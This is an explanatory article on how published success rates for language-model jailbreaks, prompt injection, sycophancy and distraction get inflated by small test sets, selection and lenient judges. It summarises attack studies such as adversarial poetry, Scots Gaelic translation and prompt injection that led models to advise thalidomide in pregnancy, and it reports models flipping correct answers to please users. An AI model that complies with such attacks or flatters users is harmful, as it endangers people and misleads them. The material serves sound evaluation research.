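# Effect size inflation and publication bias in published findings on language-model vulnerabilities

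## What does it mean to say that a published vulnerability is inflated?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write text, including computer code. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, to keep to a correct answer when a user objects, and to ignore irrelevant details. Researchers test how often that training fails and usually report the failures as percentages, some of them very high. A published vulnerability is *inflated* when its percentage is higher than the true one, which is what the same kind of test would give on average if nobody had selected the result and nothing in the measurement pushed it upward. An inflated vulnerability may still be real, and inflation doesn't imply dishonesty, since most of the choices that produce it look reasonable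 one at a time.

### Jailbreaks, sycophancy and distraction

A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or delivering a request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful requests, and the model answers 5 of them when a researcher simply asks and 60 when the researcher uses the attack. The attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests in the set for which a judge decides that the attack obtained the forbidden answer, is then 60%. The judge may be a person, a keyword-matching rule, a trained classifier or another language model.

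*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user. A researcher might ask a model 200 factual questions, reply to every answer with "I don't think that's right", and count how many answers change. If 50 do, the flip rate is 25%. Other researchers include the user's opinion in the question and measure excess agreement, which is how much more often the answer matches that opinion than when the user expresses none.

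In a test of *distraction*, the researcher adds irrelevant text to a problem and checks whether accuracy falls. A model might solve 90% of 200 arithmetic word problems as written, but only 78% when each includes an irrelevant sentence.

These figures are invented, but they have the structure of real ones. In each example, the effect size is the difference between the rate with the attack, pressure or distraction and the rate without it, which is called the baseline. The jailbreak's effect is 55 percentage points, because the model answered 5% of the requests without it. The sycophancy example still needs a baseline, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and a few answers would change if the researcher merely asked again. If 20 of the 200 did, the challenge accounts for 15 points, not 25. An author can also choose whichever scale sounds best, since the fall from 90% to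 78% is a loss of 12 points, a 13% relative drop in accuracy, or a 120% rise in errors.

Real baselines can be surprisingly high. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an evaluation by Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. With no attack, the prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B, two small open models from 2023. Attributing a 60% attack success rate on that set entirely to the attack would greatly overstate its effect on both models.

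Each question or request in a test set is an *item*. Asking a model 200 questions ten times each yields 2,000 answers but only 200 items, and the number of items limits how far the result generalises to other questions.

### Existence claims and rate claims

The claim that a failure can happen is an existence claim, and one reproducible example is enough to prove it. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer from a model, and other people can repeat the exchange, then that model's refusals can be bypassed. Much *red teaming*, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, aims only to show that such failures are possible. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

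A rate claim concerns how often a failure occurs or how large an effect is. A single working example is almost no evidence for such a claim. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%. The evidence is often even weaker because the reader doesn't know how many attempts preceded the one shown. Someone who tries an attack with a 1% success rate a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one working example (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), and a screenshot of that example looks the same as one from an attack that works every time.

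A rate claim must also specify a population. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to state what counts as success, which range of requests the figure represents, and under what conditions the attack runs. Together these define the *estimand*, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. In their hypothetical example, a team's new jailbreak scores 65% where an existing one scores 40%. The comparison can't be inflated as a description of those particular runs. But if the team concludes that its method is better in general, it is using the two percentages to estimate how the methods perform beyond those runs, and these estimates can be too high.

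A percentage can also mislead by measuring an easier kind of success than the reader assumes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method effectively scored a success if any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the other method had only one response per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Both rates may be correct. Security researchers can reasonably argue for reporting the worst case an attacker could cause, but that is a different estimand from the typical case.

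### Where inflation can enter

The prompts a study uses can distort its success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 prompts behind those high baselines, they found some that hardly break any provider's rules, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Every answer to a harmless prompt still counted as a safety failure. Selecting prompts from a sound set can also distort the rate. In *Position*, a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note that the common sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers often use a fraction of them, in some papers as few as 40, and in many cases leave little or no record of how they chose. Some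 researchers use a subset to focus on harder prompts, which would lower the success rate, so an undocumented subset makes a figure less certain without showing that it is too high.

The choice of settings and the number of attempts can also inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, under several set-ups that a researcher might adopt in good faith. Among those that included a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. A team that tried them all and reported the highest would gain up to 14 percentage points without improving the attack. Extra attempts at each request also raise the ASR if one success is enough for the request to count.

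A human or automated judge has to decide whether each response complies, and a judge that mistakes evasive or garbled text for compliance inflates the number of successes. Arithmetic problems mostly avoid this problem because they have an answer key.

The way results are analyzed can also inflate an effect. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) re-examined a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues on "emotional" prompts, which add a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" to a task. Li and colleagues tried 11 phrases and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, they emphasized the best-performing phrase. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original results over all the phrases, the relative gain on the same family of tasks was 4.42%. The prompts were meant to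 improve a model's answers, not break its safeguards, but the same arithmetic applies to vulnerabilities.

The last stage is the decision to publish. A researcher may drop an attack that barely works, or a reviewer may find it uninteresting, and the published papers then overstate how well attacks of that type work. Machine learning has at least one documented case of a literature that looks like this. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Jailbreak research is a very different field, but the habit of comparing new methods with weak baselines is probably not confined to work on fluid flow.

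### Random error and systematic error

These sources distort results in two ways, which need different remedies. Random error is the scatter that comes from testing a limited sample. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 prompts succeed, so the measured rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 58%. This error is as likely to lower a result as to raise it, so by itself it does not inflate results. Selection inflates them by favoring the results that error has raised. If ten attacks all have a true rate of 50% and only the one with the highest measured rate is published, its published rate will average around 56%, an instance of the winner's curse.

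Systematic error pushes every result of a given design in the same direction. A test set full of harmless prompts labelled as harmful will overstate a model's failures whether it holds 160 prompts or 16,000, because a larger set narrows the interval around the estimate without correcting the error. Repeating the study doesn't help either if the repeat has the same flaw. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) notes that in laboratory work, a design shortcoming shared by an original experiment and all its replications can invalidate all of them.

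For studies of a given design, with α standing for the estimand, the two parts add up:

inflation = systematic error + selection effect

Systematic error here is the average result of all studies run, minus α. The selection effect is the average result of the published studies, minus the average result of all studies run. Increasing the items from 150 to 15,000 cuts the standard deviation from 4 points to 0.4, which leaves very little chance variation to select on but doesn't change the systematic error.

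Hand-picked settings can inflate a result in two ways. Part of the winning configuration's lead may be luck, which will disappear when the experiment is repeated. But some configurations really do favour the attack, and will do so every time they are used. The figure is then repeatable but still too high as an estimate of how well the attack works under ordinary settings.

Systematic error can also lower a measured success rate. In an experiment on Llama 2 7B, Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling an invisible whitespace character reduced an attack's success rate by 28%. When such an error affects the older attack in a comparison, it understates that attack's success rate and inflates the newer attack's advantage.

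### The precedent in psychology and medicine

Other sciences met these problems earlier and have measured them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to show how easily honest-looking methods could support a false claim. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and found, with statistical significance, that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger. The data were genuine, but the absurd result came from undisclosed choices about what to collect and how to analyse it. They coined the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for such choices.

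"False-Positive Psychology" simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed. A single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. When researchers could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. When they could also recruit a few more participants, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions, it reached 60.7%. Researchers studying a language model can make at least as many such choices about prompts, models, judges and sampling settings.

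In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the replications, although the replications had on average a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The mean effect, as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Tyner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger project across the social sciences, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Of the 164 papers they tested, 49.3% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They point out that some decline was bound to occur because they repeated only positive results, a selection that leaves out studies that happened to underestimate their effects.

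*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the publishing filter more directly by comparing ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, for which a journal reviews the study plan and decides to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Bias might not explain the whole 52-point gap, because the researchers who used registered reports chose the format themselves and may have kept it for hypotheses they doubted. But that preference would have to be very strong to explain most of the gap.

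The same list of places to look for inflation applies to language models, but none of these percentages carries over. Psychologists selected results mainly for statistical significance, whereas a jailbreak paper attracts notice through a high success rate, and Beyer and colleagues observe that safety evaluations rarely report any uncertainty. New data are also often cheaper to collect when the subject is a program.

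Unlike the other fields, medicine has a nearly complete record of drug trials to compare with the journals, because companies seeking approval in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison. For 12 older antidepressants, the standardised effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA files, so publication had enlarged the apparent benefit by about a third. For four newer drugs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.24. Over the same period, the share of unsuccessful trials that companies published faithfully rose from 11% to 47%, after new rules on registration. Researchers who attack language models file no such protocols with a regulator, so estimates of how far their published rates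 exceed the true ones must rely on less direct evidence.

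## How much can a small set of test prompts exaggerate an effect?

The random error in a success rate shrinks as the test set grows. For n independent items and a success rate p, its typical size is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is largest when p is 50%. The usual 95% interval, called the normal approximation, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

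### Intervals for small sets and extreme rates

The normal approximation is adequate in the middle of the scale but fails near 0% and 100%, where many jailbreak results lie. If an attack succeeds on 49 of 50 items, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. If it succeeds on all 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 20 harmful requests that they had written as poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all 20 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano with none, so the normal interval has zero width for both models.

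The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error for 20 items would be 6.7 points, and a score of 100% would be 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 16% for GPT-5 nano.

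| Items | Standard error at 50% | Normal interval at 50% | Wilson interval at 50% | Wilson interval if every item succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36.1–63.9% | 36.6–63.4% | 92.9–100% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40.2–59.8% | 40.4–59.6% | 96.3–100% |
| 520 | 2.2 points | 45.7–54.3% | 45.7–54.3% | 99.3–100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, built by resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.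 Most benchmark papers don't appear to report intervals at all. Arawjo cites a survey of over 400 of them in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Random error inflates reported effects when findings are selected based on their results. Suppose an irrelevant sentence lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points, from 52.5% to 47.5%, and a researcher tests 100 items with the sentence and a separate 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or 7.1 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 13.9 points.

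The true effect is 5 points, so this researcher can't get a result that is both significant and accurate. The study's power, meaning its chance of reaching significance, is about 11%. When it does reach significance, the measured effect averages 17.2 points, more than three times the true effect. About one significant result in 28 has the wrong sign, so the distraction seems to help.

The method comes from *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), which named the two errors Type M, for magnitude, and Type S, for sign. The paper calls the average overstatement among significant results the *exaggeration ratio*. This ratio is only 1.12 at the conventional target of 80% power, but it starts to become a problem when power drops below about 50%. For the same 5-point effect, the figures change with the number of items as follows.

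| Items per condition | Smallest significant difference | Power | Average significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 11% | 17.2 points |
| 400 | 6.9 points | 29% | 9.2 points |
| 1,570 | 3.5 points | 80% | 5.6 points |

The calculation needs a plausible true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study. In their main example, a survey of 2,972 people had found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Given the literature on sex ratios, even a 1-point true difference was implausible. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way. For a new jailbreak there is often no such literature, so a researcher can only try several assumed effects and report the exaggeration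 under each.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he wouldn't typically use Type M and Type S calculations directly, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, given how firmly Gelman and Carlin's 2014 article recommends the calculations. The disagreement is about whether researchers should do the calculations routinely, and it doesn't change the arithmetic of how selection inflates estimates.

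Filters other than significance also exaggerate effects, and safety researchers seldom run significance tests. Suppose researchers write up the 100-item experiment only when accuracy falls by at least 10 points, because smaller drops seem uninteresting. About 24% of the experiments pass, and their average drop is 14.2 points, still almost three times the true drop. Picking the best of many settings is another such filter.

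Large effects are much less prone to exaggeration. For the invented jailbreak that raises compliance from 5% to 60%, again with 100 items per condition, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points. Practically every such experiment yields a significant result, so selecting on significance barely changes the average estimate. Even an estimate two standard errors too high would be 66 points instead of 55. A small test set is therefore a poor explanation for the highest jailbreak rates, but a better one for modest effects of distraction or flattery and for claims that one attack or model beats another by a few points.

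In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) gave four small open models 50 forced-choice prompts in English and 50 culturally adapted ones in Hindi, and found sycophancy 12 to 16 points higher in Hindi. When the prompts were split into three types of 15 to 20 items each, only two comparisons reached significance, with gaps of 20 and 25 points. Three of the models also showed a 13.3-point gap on opinion questions, but that is a difference of two prompts out of 15 and could not have been significant. Sattigeri reports these smaller gaps too and calls the findings preliminary, but the significant gaps are the largest ones, so a reader who remembers only those will have an exaggerated impression of the effect.

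Those two results also show that the normal approximation is unreliable when counts are near zero. The reported p-values, 0.035 and 0.017, match counts of 4 against 0 and 5 against 0 out of 20. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the approximation, gives 0.11 and 0.047 for the same counts, so the first result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

Researchers can often gain power without writing more items by using the same items in both conditions. Differences in difficulty then cancel, and the comparison depends only on items whose outcome changes. If the irrelevant sentence changes 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the standard error falls from 7.1 points to about 3.8, and power rises from 11% to roughly a quarter. Mixed models, which separate variation between items from variation within them, apply the same idea to more complicated designs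 such as the arithmetic test GSM-Symbolic.

### How much power do the usual test sets have?

Low power was a known problem in language processing before chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined published claims of improvement on GLUE, a then-standard set of language-understanding tasks, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews with 1,821 test sentences, a new system had to gain about 1.02 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the average gain that papers claimed was 0.57 points. They also looked at experiments from a 2019 conference that had people rate computer-written text, and 69% of these used 100 items or fewer. The models are now obsolete, but 100 items is still a common size for a jailbreak experiment.

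Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly audited eight safety test sets. Kaur asked how likely each would be to detect a drop in a model's harm rate (the share of prompts that produce a harmful output) from 1% to 0.5%. This probability, the test's power, is 22.6% for AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. Across the eight sets, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Power is low because the expected number of harmful outputs is small. On AdvBench, the worse model would produce about five and the better one two or three.

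Kaur puts the requirement for 80% power at 3,679 prompts per model. The standard formula for comparing two proportions reproduces it:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680

Here 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, and the one-prompt difference comes from rounding. A one-sided test can detect only an improvement. The more common two-sided test requires 4,670 prompts.

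These figures depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed and applied to every set alike. Two of the sets don't measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the eight sets have adequate power. Bounding one model's rate is also much easier than comparing two models. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The audit therefore applies most directly to comparisons between models that rarely produce harmful output when nobody is attacking them. If a developer finds a statistically significant improvement on AdvBench at such low rates, the winner's curse makes the new model look safer than it is.

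A comparison between two models shows how much a conclusion can depend on a few dozen answers. In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason before answering, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the public test sets alone could support this claim when o1 was compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to estimate the counts by measuring a published chart.

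| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused (automated judge) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused (human labels) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The p-values are correct for the test used. On XSTest the difference is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +9, so the data are compatible with either no advantage for o1 or a sizeable one. On StrongREJECT the advantage is clear with the automated judge but not with the human labels. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public data can't establish an improvement on both measures, although they consider the original finding sound because OpenAI also had larger internal test sets.

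However, their test treats the two models' answers as separate samples, even though both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 made 18 errors and Claude made 28, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many of those errors were on the same prompts. If Claude got every prompt wrong that o1 did, the models differ on ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and an exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.002. If no errors overlap, the models differ on 46 prompts, 28 that Claude got wrong and 18 that o1 did, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.18. We can't tell from the totals which case is closer to the truth, so "inconclusive" is the right verdict on the published counts, but the individual answers might change it.

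### Repeated runs of the same items

Running each prompt several times is cheaper than writing new ones, and it makes the totals look impressive. But answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, is the *design effect*. If a researcher collects m responses to each item, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same item, then

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

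and the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by DEFF. When ρ is 0, every response counts in full. When ρ is 1, each repeat merely copies the first, and only the number of items matters.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions that an attacker slips into a patient's messages could make a model recommend a dangerous treatment. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 dialogues without it. If the 108 dialogues were independent, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate would be 88% to 97%. But they come from only 12 clinical scenarios, each run three times on each of three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Five of the 12 scenarios concern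 red ginseng alone, and four concern the opioid oxycodone.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time, 36 out of 36 each. For either model, 36 independent successes would put the true rate above 90%, but 12 would put it only above 76%. All six failures of the attack came from Claude 3 Haiku, in three scenarios. It refused all three times to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, and resisted three more times across two opioid scenarios. From these counts, ρ for Claude is roughly 0.63, which gives a design effect of 2.25 and makes its 36 dialogues equivalent to about 16 independent ones. More repeats of these 12 scenarios would add little, because as m grows, the effective size approaches the number of items divided by ρ, a limit of about 19 independent dialogues.

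A gap of 91 points is far too large for chance, so the finding that the attack works still stands, but the 94% figure may not describe medical advice in general. The follow-up on stronger models is narrower still. Lee and colleagues ran the thalidomide scenario five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the attack succeeded five, five and four times. This is good evidence that the attack can succeed on all three models, but any success rate estimated from it would rest on a single scenario.

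Different prompts can be near-copies too. Test sets often contain families of requests built from one template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide as much information as about 274 independent prompts. Published reports can also leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. The 95% interval for the rate of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives one response, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

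Repeating a prompt is still useful, because a single response is an unreliable guide to how a model handles it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on 876 harmful requests with no attack added. Each model answered each request 20 times, under five random seeds and four values of *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label 92.5% of the time overall, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

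Some of the instability came from the judge, which can label similar responses differently. On Llama, much of it came from requests for copyrighted text, where it's least clear what the model should do. The flips go in both directions, so one response per prompt still gives an unbiased average over the whole set, but it can't reliably identify the dangerous prompts. A researcher who mainly needs the average and can collect 1,000 responses will estimate it more precisely with 1,000 different prompts than with 100 prompts run ten times each.

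### Twenty poems and 1,200

In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues ran a small set and a large set of prompts on the same 25 models from 2024 and 2025, so the results can be compared directly. The small set of 20 hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. For the large set, another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned 1,200 harmful prompts from the industry group MLCommons into verse. These poems succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same prompts in prose.

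| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 converted prompts | The same 1,200 in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of all 25 models | 62% | 43.1% | 8.1% |

Chance in sampling a small set of poems is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap on its own. The 20 poems produced 500 responses, and the success rates of individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%. Treating each poem as one observation gives a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 70%, well above 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the converted prompts was 66.7%, also far below the 84% lower bound of its earlier Wilson interval. These intervals account for chance in drawing items from a pool of similar ones, but the converted prompts came from a different pool.

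The two sets differed in authorship, language and topic. People wrote the first in English and Italian, and a model wrote the second in English only. Six of the 20 hand-written poems concerned cyberattacks, and these averaged 78%, while the converted MLCommons prompts were spread evenly over 12 categories that include defamation, hate and specialised advice. The gap is smaller where the topics match. The seven hand-written poems about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons averaged 53%, against 45% for the converted prompts in the corresponding category, and seven poems are too few to distinguish those rates.

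Selection may have contributed too. Bisconti and colleagues call the poems "curated" and head their results "Top 20", so they may have discarded weaker ones. They report no prose baseline for the 20, so we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse. For the converted prompts, verse raised compliance by 35 percentage points on average, a bit over a fivefold increase. The abstract's "up to 18 times" comes from Qwen3-Max, the most extreme of the 25 models, whose prose baseline was only 2.9%. At the other end, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied slightly less often with the verse than with the prose.

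## Does the way success is judged inflate jailbreak rates?

Testing more items makes a success rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for a judge that counts failed attacks as successes. Judges can also miss real successes. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. One attack scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

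### Keywords, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest way to judge success is to search the response for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". If none appear, the attack counts as successful, even if the response is garbled or answers a different question. This method can also miss a success, for instance when the model apologises and then complies.

A trained classifier is a model that its developers have tuned on labelled examples. One of the most widely used, a version of Llama 2 13B, comes with the HarmBench test set. Classifiers work best on text that resembles their training data, and a new attack may produce something quite different. Some researchers use moderation filters, which detect toxic content rather than compliance. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that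 a harmful answer can use neutral language.

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge success from the request and response, with or without a detailed rubric. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that such judges often rely on surface cues like "sure" and misclassify harmful content in fiction. The success rate from a simple yes-or-no prompt differed from the human rate by 11.66 points. The classifier LlamaGuard differed by 8.33 points and a panel of several model agents by only 0.34, though the panel used about 18 times as much text as LlamaGuard. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether a judge was too lenient or too strict.

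Human raters usually provide the reference labels, but they also make mistakes and may apply different definitions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a useless answer no credit. A useless reply from a model that tried to comply is therefore a success under the first definition and a failure under the second, even if nobody has made a mistake.

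### How judge errors change the reported rate

Let a be the true success rate. Of every 100 responses, 100a are real successes, and the judge recognises a share of them equal to its TPR. The other 100(1 − a) are failures, and the judge wrongly counts a share equal to its FPR. Adding the two groups gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and the judge labels 90% of real successes and 10% of failures as successes. The expected reported success rate is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. About two-thirds of the recorded successes are false, even though the judge is right about 90% of responses.

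The same judge understates high rates. When the true rate is 90%, the measured rate is 82%. At a true rate of 50%, false positives and false negatives cancel. In general, they cancel when the true rate a equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The judge overstates rates below that point and understates rates above it.

The effect of an attack, measured against the baseline, behaves differently. If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without the attack, then

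reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

A judge's errors could make an attack that raises compliance from 5% to 60% appear to raise it from 14% to 58%, so the reported effect would be 44 points instead of 55. A judge can therefore inflate a success rate while shrinking the effect. To inflate the effect, it has to be more lenient towards the attacked responses than towards the baseline ones.

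### Correcting a reported rate

Solving the formula for a gives a correction:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (14 − 10) / (90 − 10) recovers the true 5%. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the TPR exceeds the FPR, since otherwise the judge is no better than guessing.

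The correction becomes unstable when the judge's TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the gap between them. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of that gap. With 100 items and the judge above, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4 points, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. With a judge whose TPR is 60% and FPR is 40%, the standard error is about 25 points, so the corrected figure is nearly useless.

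In practice, researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Suppose they check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge counted 10 as successes. The 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If the reported success rate is 14%, correcting it with those two limits gives about 10% and an impossible −5%. With a hundred labels, researchers can show that most of the recorded successes could be false, but they can't determine the true rate.

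### StrongREJECT and the empty jailbreak

Souly and colleagues found that most of the earlier automated judges they tested overstated how well jailbreaks work, compared with human ratings. They started partly from a 2023 paper by Yong and colleagues, which claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates requests into Scots Gaelic. That paper illustrated the attack with the opening lines of a reply to a question about explosives. Souly and colleagues repeated the question and published three full replies, which all began much like the original but contained no useful information. This undermines the example, and Souly and colleagues report that the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent, but neither finding gives a corrected success rate.

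Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a rater can check, and its own judge. A language model decides whether a response is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the judge calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest marks for content. A reply with a 3 on both scales scores 0.5.

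Souly and colleagues then compared nine automated judges with human raters. Five raters scored 1,361 responses to 60 of the requests, covering 17 attacks. The responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The table shows six of the nine judges. Bias is the judge's average score minus the raters' average, with responses scored from 0 to 1. Rank agreement measures how closely the judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the raters' ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

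| Judge | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked only about refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

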